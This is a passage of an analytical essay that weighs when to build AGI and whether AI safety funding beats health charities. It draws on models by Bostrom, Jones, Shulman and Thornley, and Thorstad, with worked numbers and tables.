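Suppose AI risk is 20% today and falls by 5% of its value each year. If the yearly chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1%, people should launch AGI when AI risk reaches 0.001 ÷ 0.051, or about 2%. That takes about 46 years. The wait raises humanity's chance of survival from 80% to about 94%.

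The result is very different for one person who wants to live to see AGI. Someone with an average of 40 years left has about a 2.5% chance of dying each year, assuming that chance is constant. The target risk is then 0.025 ÷ 0.075, or 33%. AI risk is already below that, so this person should want AGI now. Waiting 46 years would cut their chance of living through a safe launch from 80% to about 31%.

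| Yearly hazard during the wait | AI risk at which to launch | Wait, if AI risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.02% | 138 years |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 92 years |
| 0.1% | 2% | 46 years |
| 1% | 17% | 4 years |
| 2.5% | 33% | None |

The danger from AI and the speed of safety research are the same in every row. Two people who agree on both can therefore still disagree by a century about when to build AGI, because they have different disasters in mind. The 0.1% row is close to Ord's estimate for all existential risks except AI, and the superforecasters' figures for extinction are nearer the top row. A ruler who puts the yearly chance of losing power in a war at 1%, and expects AGI to prevent it, would wait only four years.

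This version of the rule counts only whether people reach the later era. It gives no value to their lives during the wait and treats every safe launch as equally good. It also assumes that safety research can keep removing 5% of the remaining risk every year for decades. If progress stopped after ten years, with AI risk at 12%, people should launch then, because further waiting would only add state risk.

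### The surgery analogy

In a working paper, Bostrom develops the personal version of the comparison. He likens building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a heart patient, whereas some writers liken it to Russian roulette, which a healthy person can refuse to play. Without surgery, the patient is unlikely to die on any given day but will probably die within months. Surgery might kill the patient at once or give them many more years. On this view, everyone alive is in a similar position, because 170,000 people die every day and the rest will die within decades.

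The simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Let *m*0 be the yearly death rate without it and *m*1 the rate after a successful launch, so that the average remaining lifespan is 1/*m*0 or 1/*m*1. Let *q*0 and *q*1 be the quality of life before and after. Launching increases people's expected years of life, adjusted for quality, if the chance that it kills everyone is below

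1 − (*q*0 × *m*1) ÷ (*q*1 × *m*0)

Bostrom puts the average remaining lifespan without superintelligence at 40 years, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. The average remaining lifespan would then be 1,400 years. If life is no better than before, people gain on average from building superintelligence as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence extends the average remaining lifespan only to 60 years, the threshold is 33%, or 67% if life also becomes twice as good.

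The 97% figure is less impressive than it sounds. At that level of risk, people would have an average of 42 years left, slightly more than they have now, but there would be only a 3% chance that anyone survived the launch. In a discussion under the paper's online version, Bostrom says he chose the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when AI risk is high.

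### What changes the timing

Bostrom also lets people choose the launch date, as a patient can postpone surgery until surgeons get better at it. The result is close to the simple rule. Counting the years people live before the launch changes the target to (*m*0 − *m*1) ÷ (*m*0 + *s*), which lowers it from 33% to 32% in the earlier example.

The table shows the best waiting time in four of his models if safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Each row adds an assumption to those in the row above.

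| What people value | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| Later years count less (3% a year) | At once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| Life after AGI is twice as good | At once | At once | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
| Each extra year adds less than the last | At once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

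In the model, the best wait before launching AGI is longest when safety research makes moderate progress. If the risk of AGI killing everyone starts at 50% and only years of life count, the best wait is 9.4 years when research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. It is only 1.7 years when research removes 90%, because the problem is soon nearly solved. When research removes 1%, launching immediately is best, despite the 50% risk, because most people now alive would die before AGI became much safer.

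Discounting, which means caring less about a benefit because it comes later, usually lengthens the wait. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life is worth about 33 years today, and an expected 40 years is worth about 18. That alone lowers the now-or-never threshold from 97% to 44%. Even a billion-year lifespan would make little difference, because its present value would still be about 33 years.

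If life after AGI would be much better, discounting can shorten the wait, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner. In the example where AI risk falls by 5% a year, if life after AGI is twice as good, a 3% discount rate raises the target risk from 33% to 38%. Even if life became infinitely better, the target would rise only to 52%. This limit comes from the simple rule with the discount rate added to the death rate, which gives 0.055 ÷ 0.105. When AI risk is above 52%, people should wait however good life after AGI would be, because waiting improves their chance of reaching it.

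Bostrom also considers that people may value a tenth extra century less than the first. Few people, for example, would stake their lives on a coin toss to double the years they have left. He uses a curve from health economics in which the value of a lifespan is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74. Without discounting, 1,400 years would then be worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times, and the now-or-never threshold would be 93%.

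That still seems too bold. Someone with these preferences would accept the coin toss if winning turned 40 remaining years into a little over 100, and many people would surely refuse. Economists fitted the curve to choices about lifespans of ordinary length, so it may be a poor guide to choices about 1,400 years. If years beyond the next hundred added nothing, the threshold would fall to 60%.

Giving priority to the worst-off usually favors launching AGI sooner. People who are old, ill or very poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many won't live to see a safer one. Bostrom notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger.

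The conclusion can reverse on what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that living much beyond seventy adds little. Young people would then have the most to lose from an early launch. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that extra years seem unappealing mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study by Tsevat and colleagues in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

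The argument for haste on behalf of the worst-off also assumes that they would share in the benefits, which is far from certain.

### Why a pause might come last

These models assume that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks researchers will probably learn fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when they can examine the real system and use it in their own work. He therefore separates the time until AGI exists from any deliberate pause before people use it widely.

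In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. Once AGI exists, the rate rises to 70% a year for about four months, then falls to 25% for a year, 5% for five years, and 2% after that. If the risk is 50% today, it will be 39% when AGI arrives, 27% after the first four months, and 20% after another year. Five more years would lower it only to about 16%. The best pause after AGI arrives is therefore about 1.3 years, beyond which the continuing deaths and the delay to a better life outweigh the extra safety. If today's risk is 20%, the best pause is about nine months, and if it is 95%, five years.

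If people can also speed up the first stage, doing so is best in this scenario when today's risk is 50% or less, because it starts the period of rapid safety research sooner. At 80% or more, speeding it up is no longer worthwhile. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Tests let people decide when to launch based on what they learn instead of fixing a date in advance. In the model, a more dangerous system is more likely to fail each test, and people launch once the results look good enough. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the risk at launch from 15% to 12%. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, although the average risk at launch rises slightly. Tests are useful only if the people in charge will delay the launch when a system fails.

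Following the advice to hurry is riskier than following the advice to pause. Nobody knows whether the burst of safety research will come, and a company that races to AGI may be unable to stop. Bostrom likes the idea of the leading developer using its lead for safety work, since that pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, which is too short for a pause of 1.3 years. A pause longer than the lead would need an agreement between companies or governments, which they would have to prepare before AGI existed.

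Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors verifying compliance. He worries more about open-ended bans, which could push development into military or secret programmes or become permanent. A ban could also let faster chips and better algorithms accumulate unused, so that AI advanced dangerously fast once the ban ended. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes, so his list doesn't show that most pauses would go wrong.

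### Jones's growth models

The economist Charles Jones treats AI as a state risk in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In Bostrom's summary, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

Suppose, for example, that AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that a planner can switch it off at any time and keep the gains. Suppose also that people now value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. The planner should switch AI off once another year's 1% risk of extinction outweighs another 10% rise in consumption.

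If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, the planner should run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer but carry a cumulative extinction risk of 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the planner should stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57% richer and the cumulative risk would be about 4%.

Jones's earlier work explores the same mechanism. In 2007, he and Robert Hall argued that as people get richer, each extra purchase adds less to their lives, while an extra year of life remains valuable, so they spend a larger share of their income on health. In *Life and Growth* (2016), he found that this could make it best to slow growth or direct research towards saving lives. Leopold Aschenbrenner later applied the idea to existential risk, but concluded that if richer societies spend more on safety,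 faster growth could get humanity through its most dangerous period sooner.

Jones's planner tolerates much more total risk if AI also makes people live longer. Extra money does little to make up for a risk of death, particularly for people who already have plenty, but a lower risk of dying from disease offsets it directly. For people in rich countries, most of the case for accepting a substantial extinction risk has to come from medical benefits. Someone who lives on $3 a day has more to gain from growth, if it reaches them.

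### Future generations, and what living people want

Bostrom is known partly for arguing that the future could contain vast numbers of people whose interests matter now. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom therefore finds it striking that Bostrom's paper considers only people who already exist. He accuses Bostrom of using a motte-and-bailey, a tactic in which someone makes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. According to Haggstrom, readers come away thinking that society should hurry, and Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

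In the online discussion, Bostrom says he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but he thinks it deserves some influence in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly of rival moral views. He also argues that governments behave more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Critics replied that governments plan for nuclear waste over centuries, and that any politician would think it a disaster if everyone alive became infertile. Both sides can be right, because governments can care less about future people than about current citizens and still care a great deal whether there are any future people.

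Bostrom is entitled to examine one view at a time, and his paper's title indicates that it is about existing people. But he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only on that view. He concedes that people may well quote the paper loosely.

A person-affecting view can also consider what living people want for the world after they die. Jan Kulveit commented that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Haggstrom suspects that most people would scoff at the offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030.

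Bostrom replies that care for children favours waiting but care for ageing parents favours hurrying, so the two roughly cancel out. He says the wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he left for later. The second reply is incomplete, because the people who have this wish are alive now, and a launch that killed everyone would defeat it.

The short waits in Bostrom's model depend on people giving almost no weight to the future. One commenter reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. When the risk starts at 20% and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. If people were willing to give up half their life expectancy, the best wait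 would be at least 28 years in every case the commenter examined.

### Whether AGI would deliver longer lives

No one has shown that superintelligence could stop ageing, but the now-or-never threshold can remain high even if the chance is small. If a safe superintelligence had only a 10% chance of raising the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 1,400, and otherwise left it unchanged, the expected remaining lifespan would be 176 years and the threshold would be 77%. At a 1% chance, the threshold would be about 25%.

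In Bostrom's models, the death rate drops as soon as superintelligence arrives, but he points out that treatments developed with systems just short of AGI would have to pass clinical trials and reach billions of people. If the treatments took twenty years to reach everyone, about 39% of people alive at the launch would die first at today's death rate. Some people might never get them.

The models also leave out any outcome worse than death. A commenter worried that whoever controlled superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another replied that machines would remove the economic reason for servitude, but this doesn't rule out cruelty. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AGI gives people 1,400 years of misery. If suffering deserves four times as much weight as happiness, which is the low end of MacAskill's range, the highest extinction risk worth accepting falls from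 97% to 47%. At ten times the weight, the high end, launching AGI isn't worthwhile even with no risk of extinction.

### Other ways to save lives

The surgery analogy is most convincing if the patient has no other treatment. Several commenters complained that Bostrom models a sharp fall in the death rate without AGI but never estimates how likely it is. That likelihood matters because the death rate strongly affects when to launch. In the earlier example, where AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year, people who care only about their own years of life should launch at once if the death rate stays at today's level. If ordinary medicine and specialised AI cut the death rate by nine tenths, they should wait 35 years, until AI risk has fallen to about 3%.

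Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine or in cryonics (preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later) would make it worthwhile to wait longer for AGI. But he notes that longevity research has been slow and that hardly anyone has signed up for cryonics. He is right that nobody can count on either. The possibility of progress still supports funding research on ageing before taking the risk of building AGI, because that research would save lives without any risk of extinction and give AI safety researchers more time.

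In these models, present moral catastrophes are a reason to build AGI sooner, because a higher death rate means more people die during a delay. People could instead lower the death rate directly. Preventing every death of a child under five would be an enormous achievement and would reduce the world's deaths by about 8%. But it would hardly change the best time to build AGI in these models, since most of the 170,000 daily deaths are among older people.

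### Consent

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, and launching superintelligence would be like operating on eight billion people at once. Haggstrom thinks requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, which even he considers excessive, but he wants the builders to have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He calls it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent.

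Kulveit similarly objected that the analysis puts a utilitarian planner in the patient's place. Bostrom answered that analysing a patient's options doesn't take the decision away from the patient. The same analysis could inform voters, governments or companies. He also expects an imperfect process to settle the matter, so he is more interested in how people might influence that process.

This answers the charge that the calculation itself is paternalistic, but it leaves open who may impose the risk. The analogy is weakest on that question, because a heart patient who accepts a dangerous operation doesn't endanger anyone else. A failed AGI launch would kill both the dying 80-year-old who would accept the odds and the 25-year-old who has good reason to refuse them.

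Delay also affects people who haven't agreed to it, such as a cancer patient whom AGI might have cured if not for a fifty-year moratorium. Many people would still see a difference between exposing someone to a new danger and failing to rescue them from an old one. Even if there is no difference, neither side's claim justifies letting a few companies decide. A broad vote would at least let the old and the young, or the sick and the healthy, weigh their interests against each other, though a majority could still impose a terrible risk on everyone else.

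### Long delay on the impersonal view

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* concluded that, on an impersonal view, even a very long delay could be best if it lowered existential risk. If civilisation could last a billion years, a century's delay would use up one ten-millionth of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the total risk by more than 0.00001 percentage points.

The total risk includes the state risk of the extra century, so an impersonal view supports waiting forever only if humanity can bring its other risks close to zero. At 0.1% a year, a century of waiting carries almost a 10% risk, which matters roughly a million times more than the lost time.

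The best delay also depends on the yearly hazard in the meantime. If that hazard were 0.5% instead of 0.1%, the best delay in the original example would fall from 46 years to 16. Cheap bioweapons could raise the hazard that much.

If the hazard stayed at 0.1% and people waited the full 46 years, about 69% of those alive today would die before the launch, assuming today's average death rate. Humanity's chance of survival would rise by 14 percentage points. This trade-off is terrible on a person-affecting view and excellent on an impersonal view.

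## Whether to reduce AI risk or relieve present suffering

Suppose a foundation has $1 billion to give away and its trustees care only about people who are alive today. Like Ord, they put AI risk at 10%, which they take to mean a 10% chance that everyone dies. They also believe that $1 billion of safety research would cut this risk to 9.9%. With eight billion people alive, the research would save 8 million lives on average (8 billion × 0.001), at $125 each. According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025), the best health programmes save a life for between $3,500 (vitamin A supplements) and $5,500 (mosquito nets). On these assumptions, AI safety research saves 28 to 44 times as many lives per dollar, even without counting future people.

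The trustees have simply assumed the hundredth, though, and the result changes in direct proportion to it.

| Share of AI risk that $1 billion removes | Cost per life if AI risk is 10% | Cost per life if AI risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $125 | $1,250 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | $12,500 |
| 0.03% | $4,200 | $42,000 |
| 0.01% | $12,500 | $125,000 |
| 0.001% | $125,000 | $1.25 million |

If AI risk is 10%, the research must remove more than 0.036% of that risk to save lives more cheaply than vitamin supplements, and more than 0.023% to do so more cheaply than nets. For someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI, the research would cost about $3,300 per life saved even if it removed 1% of the risk, so the two causes would be about equally cost-effective.

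Two corrections favour malaria prevention. First, many people alive today will die of something else before any AI catastrophe. If the catastrophe is equally likely to come at any time in the next hundred years, and people have an average of 40 years left, about 37% of today's population would still be alive when it came. This raises AI safety's cost per life saved from $125 to about $340. Second, a child saved from malaria has more years ahead than the average person, perhaps 60. Together, these corrections reduce AI safety's lead to a factor of about 7 to 11 per year of life saved, which is still large if the 1% is right.

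In an early estimate of this kind, *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis (2018) calculated that people would lose 247 billion years of life if everyone died tomorrow. He concluded that even fairly small reductions in the chance of extinction could be good value for people now alive. A later essay, *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, estimated that saving a life costs $375 through AI safety and $4,500 through health charities, and that work for animals achieves the equivalent of saving a human life for $450. By these figures, a donor who cares about animals would find AI safety and animal welfare about equally cost-effective.

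The essay's figures also depend heavily on its assumptions. Published estimates implied that biosecurity would cost $104,167 per life, but the essay used $1,000 as an optimistic best guess. That adjustment is larger than the gap in cost per life between AI safety and health charities. One commenter thought new donations to reduce existential risk might achieve 10 to 100 times less than the first billion dollars, because so much other money would be spent on it. This would put AI safety at $3,750 to $37,500 per life.

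### Why nobody knows the effect

Researchers have tested mosquito nets in many good studies, but nobody has observed an AI risk grant lowering the chance of extinction. If humanity survives, nobody will be able to tell which grants helped or whether the danger was real.

Models of spending on AI risk assume that it reduces the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates what share of its income a country should spend on AI risk if only existing people count. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones assumes that spending could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Across 10 million simulations with varied inputs, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP a year,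 but it is zero in a third of them, where the risk is low or spending does little to reduce it.

The average looks too high for the inputs. In Jones's main example, the United States spends 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $134,000 per person, to lower a risk from 1% to 0.67%. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person. The model appears to compare one year's lost consumption with the benefit of ten years' spending. The simulations still show how much the answer depends on an effect that Jones had to guess.

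Shulman and Thornley make a more modest assumption in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They propose that the United States spend up to $400 billion over a decade on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, and assume that this would reduce by 0.1 percentage points the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. To make this plausible, they ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. The thought experiment makes the claim easier to picture but provides no evidence for it.

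On that assumption, the programme saves 181,500 American lives on average, at about $2.2 million each. The lowest official value of a life is about $7 million, so the programme easily passes the government's own cost-benefit test. Even with a heavy discount for the delay, the benefit to Americans now alive is about $517 billion. Worldwide, the programme saves five million lives at $80,000 each, or $16,000 each if it reduces the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better guess. Preventing catastrophes can therefore be well worth the money for a government that now pays millions to save a life on the roads, even though a donor could save lives for less by buying mosquito nets.

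Safety research could also increase the risk, for example by making AI systems more useful and so speeding up their development. A commenter on the essay about future people thought it was unclear whether past work, apart from building up the field, had done more good than harm. Suppose $1 billion has a 55% chance of cutting AI risk by 1% and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. The average reduction is then 0.1%, and the cost per life saved rises from $125 to $1,250. At even odds, the average reduction is zero.

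### Thorstad's three mistakes

Counting future people seems to strongly favor reducing existential risk over relieving present suffering. Bostrom argued that if a billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, the future would hold 10^16 lives. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully and that more good lives are better, but argues that such calculations contain three mistakes.

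The first mistake is to confuse the cumulative risk over a very long time with the risk in each century. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century must be below about two in a million. Many people who worry about existential risk put this century's risk at 15–20%. Bostrom's seemingly tiny reduction in cumulative risk requires the risk to be extremely low in each of ten million centuries, and people today can do little about most of them.

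In the online discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord replied that Bostrom's argument needs only some chance, say one in a million, that the distant future will become safe regardless of any particular grant. Very low risks occur in nature, since nautiluses have survived for about 500 million years. Ord is right about what the argument requires, but a one-in-a-million chance would also reduce Bostrom's hundred million lives to a hundred, unless the future could hold far more than 10^16 people. Ord thinks the true chance is much higher.

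The second mistake is to ignore background risk. Thorstad's example is Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the value of spending $250 billion on biosecurity. They assumed that the spending would reduce biological risk by 1% in relative terms, and that extinction would mean the loss of 10^16 years of life, equivalent to a population of ten billion lasting a million years. But humanity may escape a pandemic and still die out in a nuclear war, so preventing the pandemic doesn't guarantee those million years.

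Let *v* be the years of life in a century, *r* the total risk per century, and *b* the part of it that comes from biology. If total risk stays constant, a 1% cut in biological risk that lasts for ever adds, on average,

*v* × 0.01*b* ÷ [*r* × (*r* − 0.01*b*)]

years of life. Thorstad thinks it more realistic to suppose that present spending affects only the present century. The gain is then

*v* × 0.01*b* ÷ *r*

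With ten billion people, *v* is a trillion. The table gives the cost per year of life for the three ranges of biological risk that Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered.

| Biological risk per century | Original estimate | Total risk 20%, lasting cut | Total risk 20%, cut for one century | Total risk 1%, cut for one century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–2% | $0.13–5 | $50–200 | $250–1,000 | $25–50 |
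| 0.005–0.014% | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 | $1,800–5,000 |
| 0.00016–0.008% | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $60,000–3.1 million | $3,000–150,000 |

The table has $25 where the paper prints $13, because the paper's formula gives $25. Thorstad compares these costs with about $100 per year of life for the best health charities. When total risk is 20% and the reduction in risk lasts one century, biosecurity costs more per year of life than those charities at every level of biological risk. When total risk is 1%, it costs less only in the top row.

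The third mistake is to assume that the population will grow to fill whatever space is available. Thorstad cites projections by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which women eventually have 1.66 children on average and only twenty to thirty billion more people are ever born. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, add that lesser catastrophes may reduce the population for a very long time, depending on how many children the survivors have. Preventing wars and famines might then provide much of the long-term benefit that people usually credit to preventing extinction.

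Large estimates of the value of preventing extinction may not hold even if humanity settles space. The philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled a civilisation that spreads from Earth at a tenth of the speed of light, and found that a particular investment in preventing extinction does more good than ordinary health spending if later extinction risk is below about 1.34% a century. When Thorstad changed one assumption, so that settlers take a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on to the next star, the threshold fell to about 0.145% a century.

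The small population figures weaken the case for AI safety less than they seem to. If extinction would prevent thirty billion births as well as killing eight billion people, the trustees' billion dollars would save up to 38 million lives instead of 8 million, at about $26 each. The population projection is also doubtful over such a long time. In the forum thread *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and that nobody is clearly organised to stop them. Greenblatt also expects groups with many children to make up a growing share of the population, but Thorstad argues in his paper that birth rates are falling quickly even in those groups and that children often don't share their parents' views on family size.

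### The same sums for AI

Suppose there are ten billion people, the total risk is 20% a century, and AI accounts for 10 percentage points of it. Cutting AI risk by a relative 1% then lowers the total by 0.1 percentage points. The next table gives the average gain under different assumptions about the future, and how large a cut $1 billion would have to achieve to beat Thorstad's $100 per year of life. The first row counts only the eight billion people now alive, with 40 years left each.

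| Who counts, and what happens later | Years of life gained by a 1% cut | Cost per year of life | Smallest cut that beats $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people only | 0.32 billion | $3 | 0.03% |
| Future people too; cut lasts one century; total risk otherwise stays at 20% | 5 billion | $0.20 | 0.002% |
| Future people too; cut lasts in every century | 25 billion | $0.04 | 0.0004% |
| Future people too; cut lasts one century; total risk then falls to 1% | 100 billion | $0.01 | 0.0001% |

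If $1 billion removes 1% of AI risk, AI safety comes out ahead in every row, even after Thorstad's first two corrections. It does so much better than biosecurity because its inputs include a risk at least five times as high and the trustees' assumption that a 1% cut costs $1 billion instead of $250 billion. At $250 billion, the cost in the second row would be $50 per year of life, which is only twice as cost-effective as the health charities. Ord says that if risk stays high, the value of reducing it falls from "overwhelming" to "large". This fairly describes the second row, where counting future people makes the gain about 16 times as large as in the first.

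A gain of 5 billion years of life may still seem small for the whole future of humanity, but at a risk of 20% a century, that future lasts only five centuries on average, counting the present one if civilisation survives it. Preventing an AI catastrophe now therefore saves five trillion years of life, and reducing its probability by 0.1 percentage points saves a thousandth of that in expectation. If the later risk is 1% a century, civilisation lasts a hundred centuries on average, and the same reduction saves twenty times as many years. Similarly, vaccinating a child against measles adds more years to her life in a peaceful country than in one where a war will probably kill her soon.

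The more dangerous the world will be later, the less value there is in averting any one danger now. People often argue for work on existential risk by saying that humanity is in great danger from many sources, and sceptics answer that the danger is small. If the risks go on forever, each side's argument supports the other's conclusion. Ord had already made this point in *The Precipice*.

The reversal is easy to overstate, because a pessimist about AI in particular still has more reason to work on it than an optimist does. When the cut lasts one century, the gain is 1% of *v* × (*b* ÷ *r*), where *b* is now AI risk, so it depends on AI's share of the total risk. Someone who thinks AI risk is 10% out of a total of 20% gets the same 5 billion years as someone who thinks it is 1% out of 2%. Doubling AI risk to 20% while the other dangers stay at 10 points would raise the gain to about 6.7 billion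 years, and doubling the other dangers instead would lower it to about 3.3 billion.

### The time of perils

The last row of the table represents a mild version of the "time of perils" hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that this hypothesis is the best way to reconcile high risk with the claim that reducing it has astronomical value, but he doubts that the hypothesis is true.

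AI gives the hypothesis some support. A safe AGI might protect people from pandemics, wars and its own successors, as the models of when to build AGI assume. Settlements around several stars would also be hard to destroy all at once. If either happens, getting through this century safely is worth far more than Thorstad's constant-risk formula implies. But AGI and space travel might not make people safer, and both could give them new weapons.

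Risk also has to stay low, which requires every generation to cooperate with people it will never meet. Thorstad calculates that if this generation runs a one in ten risk, a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk at all to meet a long-run target of one in a million per generation. Each generation would make the sacrifices its own caution requires, while nearly all the benefit would go to other generations. Ord agrees that keeping risk low is hard and often neglected. He suggests a constitution for humanity that would commit every generation to living within its share of a fixed budget of existential risk.

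Supporters don't have to be confident that the time of perils will end. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) supposes there is only a 10% chance that humanity could ever bring existential risk close to zero. He also supposes that preventing one catastrophe has only a 10% chance of getting humanity that far, because something else will probably destroy it first. Together, these assumptions make preventing the catastrophe a hundred times less valuable. But some estimates allow for 10^52 future people, and that number is still enormous when divided by a hundred, or even a million.

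The same reasoning applies to the AI example. Suppose there is a 99% chance that total risk stays at 20% a century forever, and a 1% chance that it falls to one in a million a century after this one. The chance of this safer future alone makes the 1% cut in AI risk worth 10 trillion years of life, about 2,000 times the rest of the cut's value. For anyone who wants to maximise the average result, Thorstad's constant-risk model is a good guide only if they are almost certain that no very safe future is possible.

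Such an average is a weak guide because nearly all of it comes from one unlikely future, and nobody has good evidence on whether the chance of that future is 1% or 0.0001%. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that the average is probably infinite, because there is some chance of infinitely many happy minds. But a donor who buys mosquito nets also leaves some chance of that future, so the nets would have infinite expected value too, and the calculation could no longer rank them against work on AI risk. Ord suggested to Thorstad that it might be better to criticize relying on averages in cases like this than to criticize how people calculate them.

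In the thread that Mathers started, Trammell defended longtermism without relying on AI, arguing that donors can always give to asteroid monitoring, which by one estimate does more than twice as much good in the long term as GiveWell's top charity does in the short term. Other participants replied that asteroids follow predictable orbits and don't react to monitoring, while researchers can't agree which AI safety work reduces the risk. One added that asteroid monitoring is worth much less if AI might soon kill everyone, which is Thorstad's point about background risk.

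### Claims that the totals leave out

All these calculations add up benefits across people. Some philosophers think morality requires comparing individual claims instead, an objection Thorstad lists but sets aside. At $6 a net, $5,500 buys about 900 nets and saves one life on average, so each net lowers someone's risk of death by about 1 in 900. If the trustees' assumption is right, the same $5,500 spent on AI safety saves 44 lives on average, but it lowers each living person's risk by about 1 in 180 million. A child who would receive a net therefore has a far stronger claim to help than any individual in the AI case.

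That seems a good reason for a small donor to choose nets, but it depends on the size of the donation. If a government spends $1 billion on AI safety, everyone alive gets a 1 in 1,000 reduction in their risk of death, about the same as a child gets from a net. It would be odd if two hundred thousand people each had a duty to fund nets, while a government that spent the same money on their behalf was free to fund AI safety. Most donors also can't appeal to a special duty to a particular child, since they never learn whom their nets saved.

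Duties to repair a wrong are different, because they fall on whoever did the wrong. A factory owner who has poisoned a village's well can't make amends by donating to a more efficient charity elsewhere. A country whose past policies impoverished another may owe it compensation even if spending the same money on AI safety would save more lives. People who have paid for factory farming all their lives may owe something to animals, although they can't compensate the ones they ate. These duties require a real connection to the wrong, and someone who has met them is free to spend what is left on whatever does the most good.

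By the same reasoning, the owners and employees of AI companies have a special duty to reduce AI risk, because they are helping to create it. They must avoid killing people before they get any credit for generosity. An AI company that gave $1 billion to malaria charities but neglected the safety of its own systems would fail in this duty, like the factory owner who builds a hospital but leaves the well poisoned.

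Distrust of tiny probabilities also affects donors and governments differently. A 10% chance of catastrophe isn't tiny, nor is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction that the trustees hope to achieve. But a donor who gives $5,500 has only a 1 in 180 million chance of preventing the catastrophe. Under a rule to ignore any chance below one in a million, no small donor would give to AI safety, even though their combined money could matter a great deal. Hardly anyone would vote in a national election under the same rule. It makes more sense to distrust the remote and enormous futures in the time of perils calculation, since the comparison that counts only existing people doesn't depend on them.

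Nobody knows most of the long-run effects of their actions, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. Thorstad's example is a driver who might run over the future founder of a world government, or that founder's chief opponent. Saving a child from malaria also has unpredictable consequences for centuries. Many longtermists hoped that preventing extinction would avoid the problem, because survival is such a large and lasting effect. Thorstad replies that if published calculations have missed three important factors, they have probably missed others, so people should have little confidence in even the rough size of their results. Mathers notes that the missing factors could equally make the future more valuable, and that Thorstad probably hasn't been looking for factors of that kind.

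Cluelessness about the long run weakens the case for AI donations more than the case for malaria donations. Even if good and bad surprises are about equally likely in the long run, there is still good evidence that malaria donations save children's lives within a few years. The only comparable benefit of AI donations is protecting people alive now, and that depends on the unmeasured effect. This is a reason to give the first row of the AI table more weight than its numbers suggest, but not to ignore the other rows.

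### Dividing resources when moral views conflict

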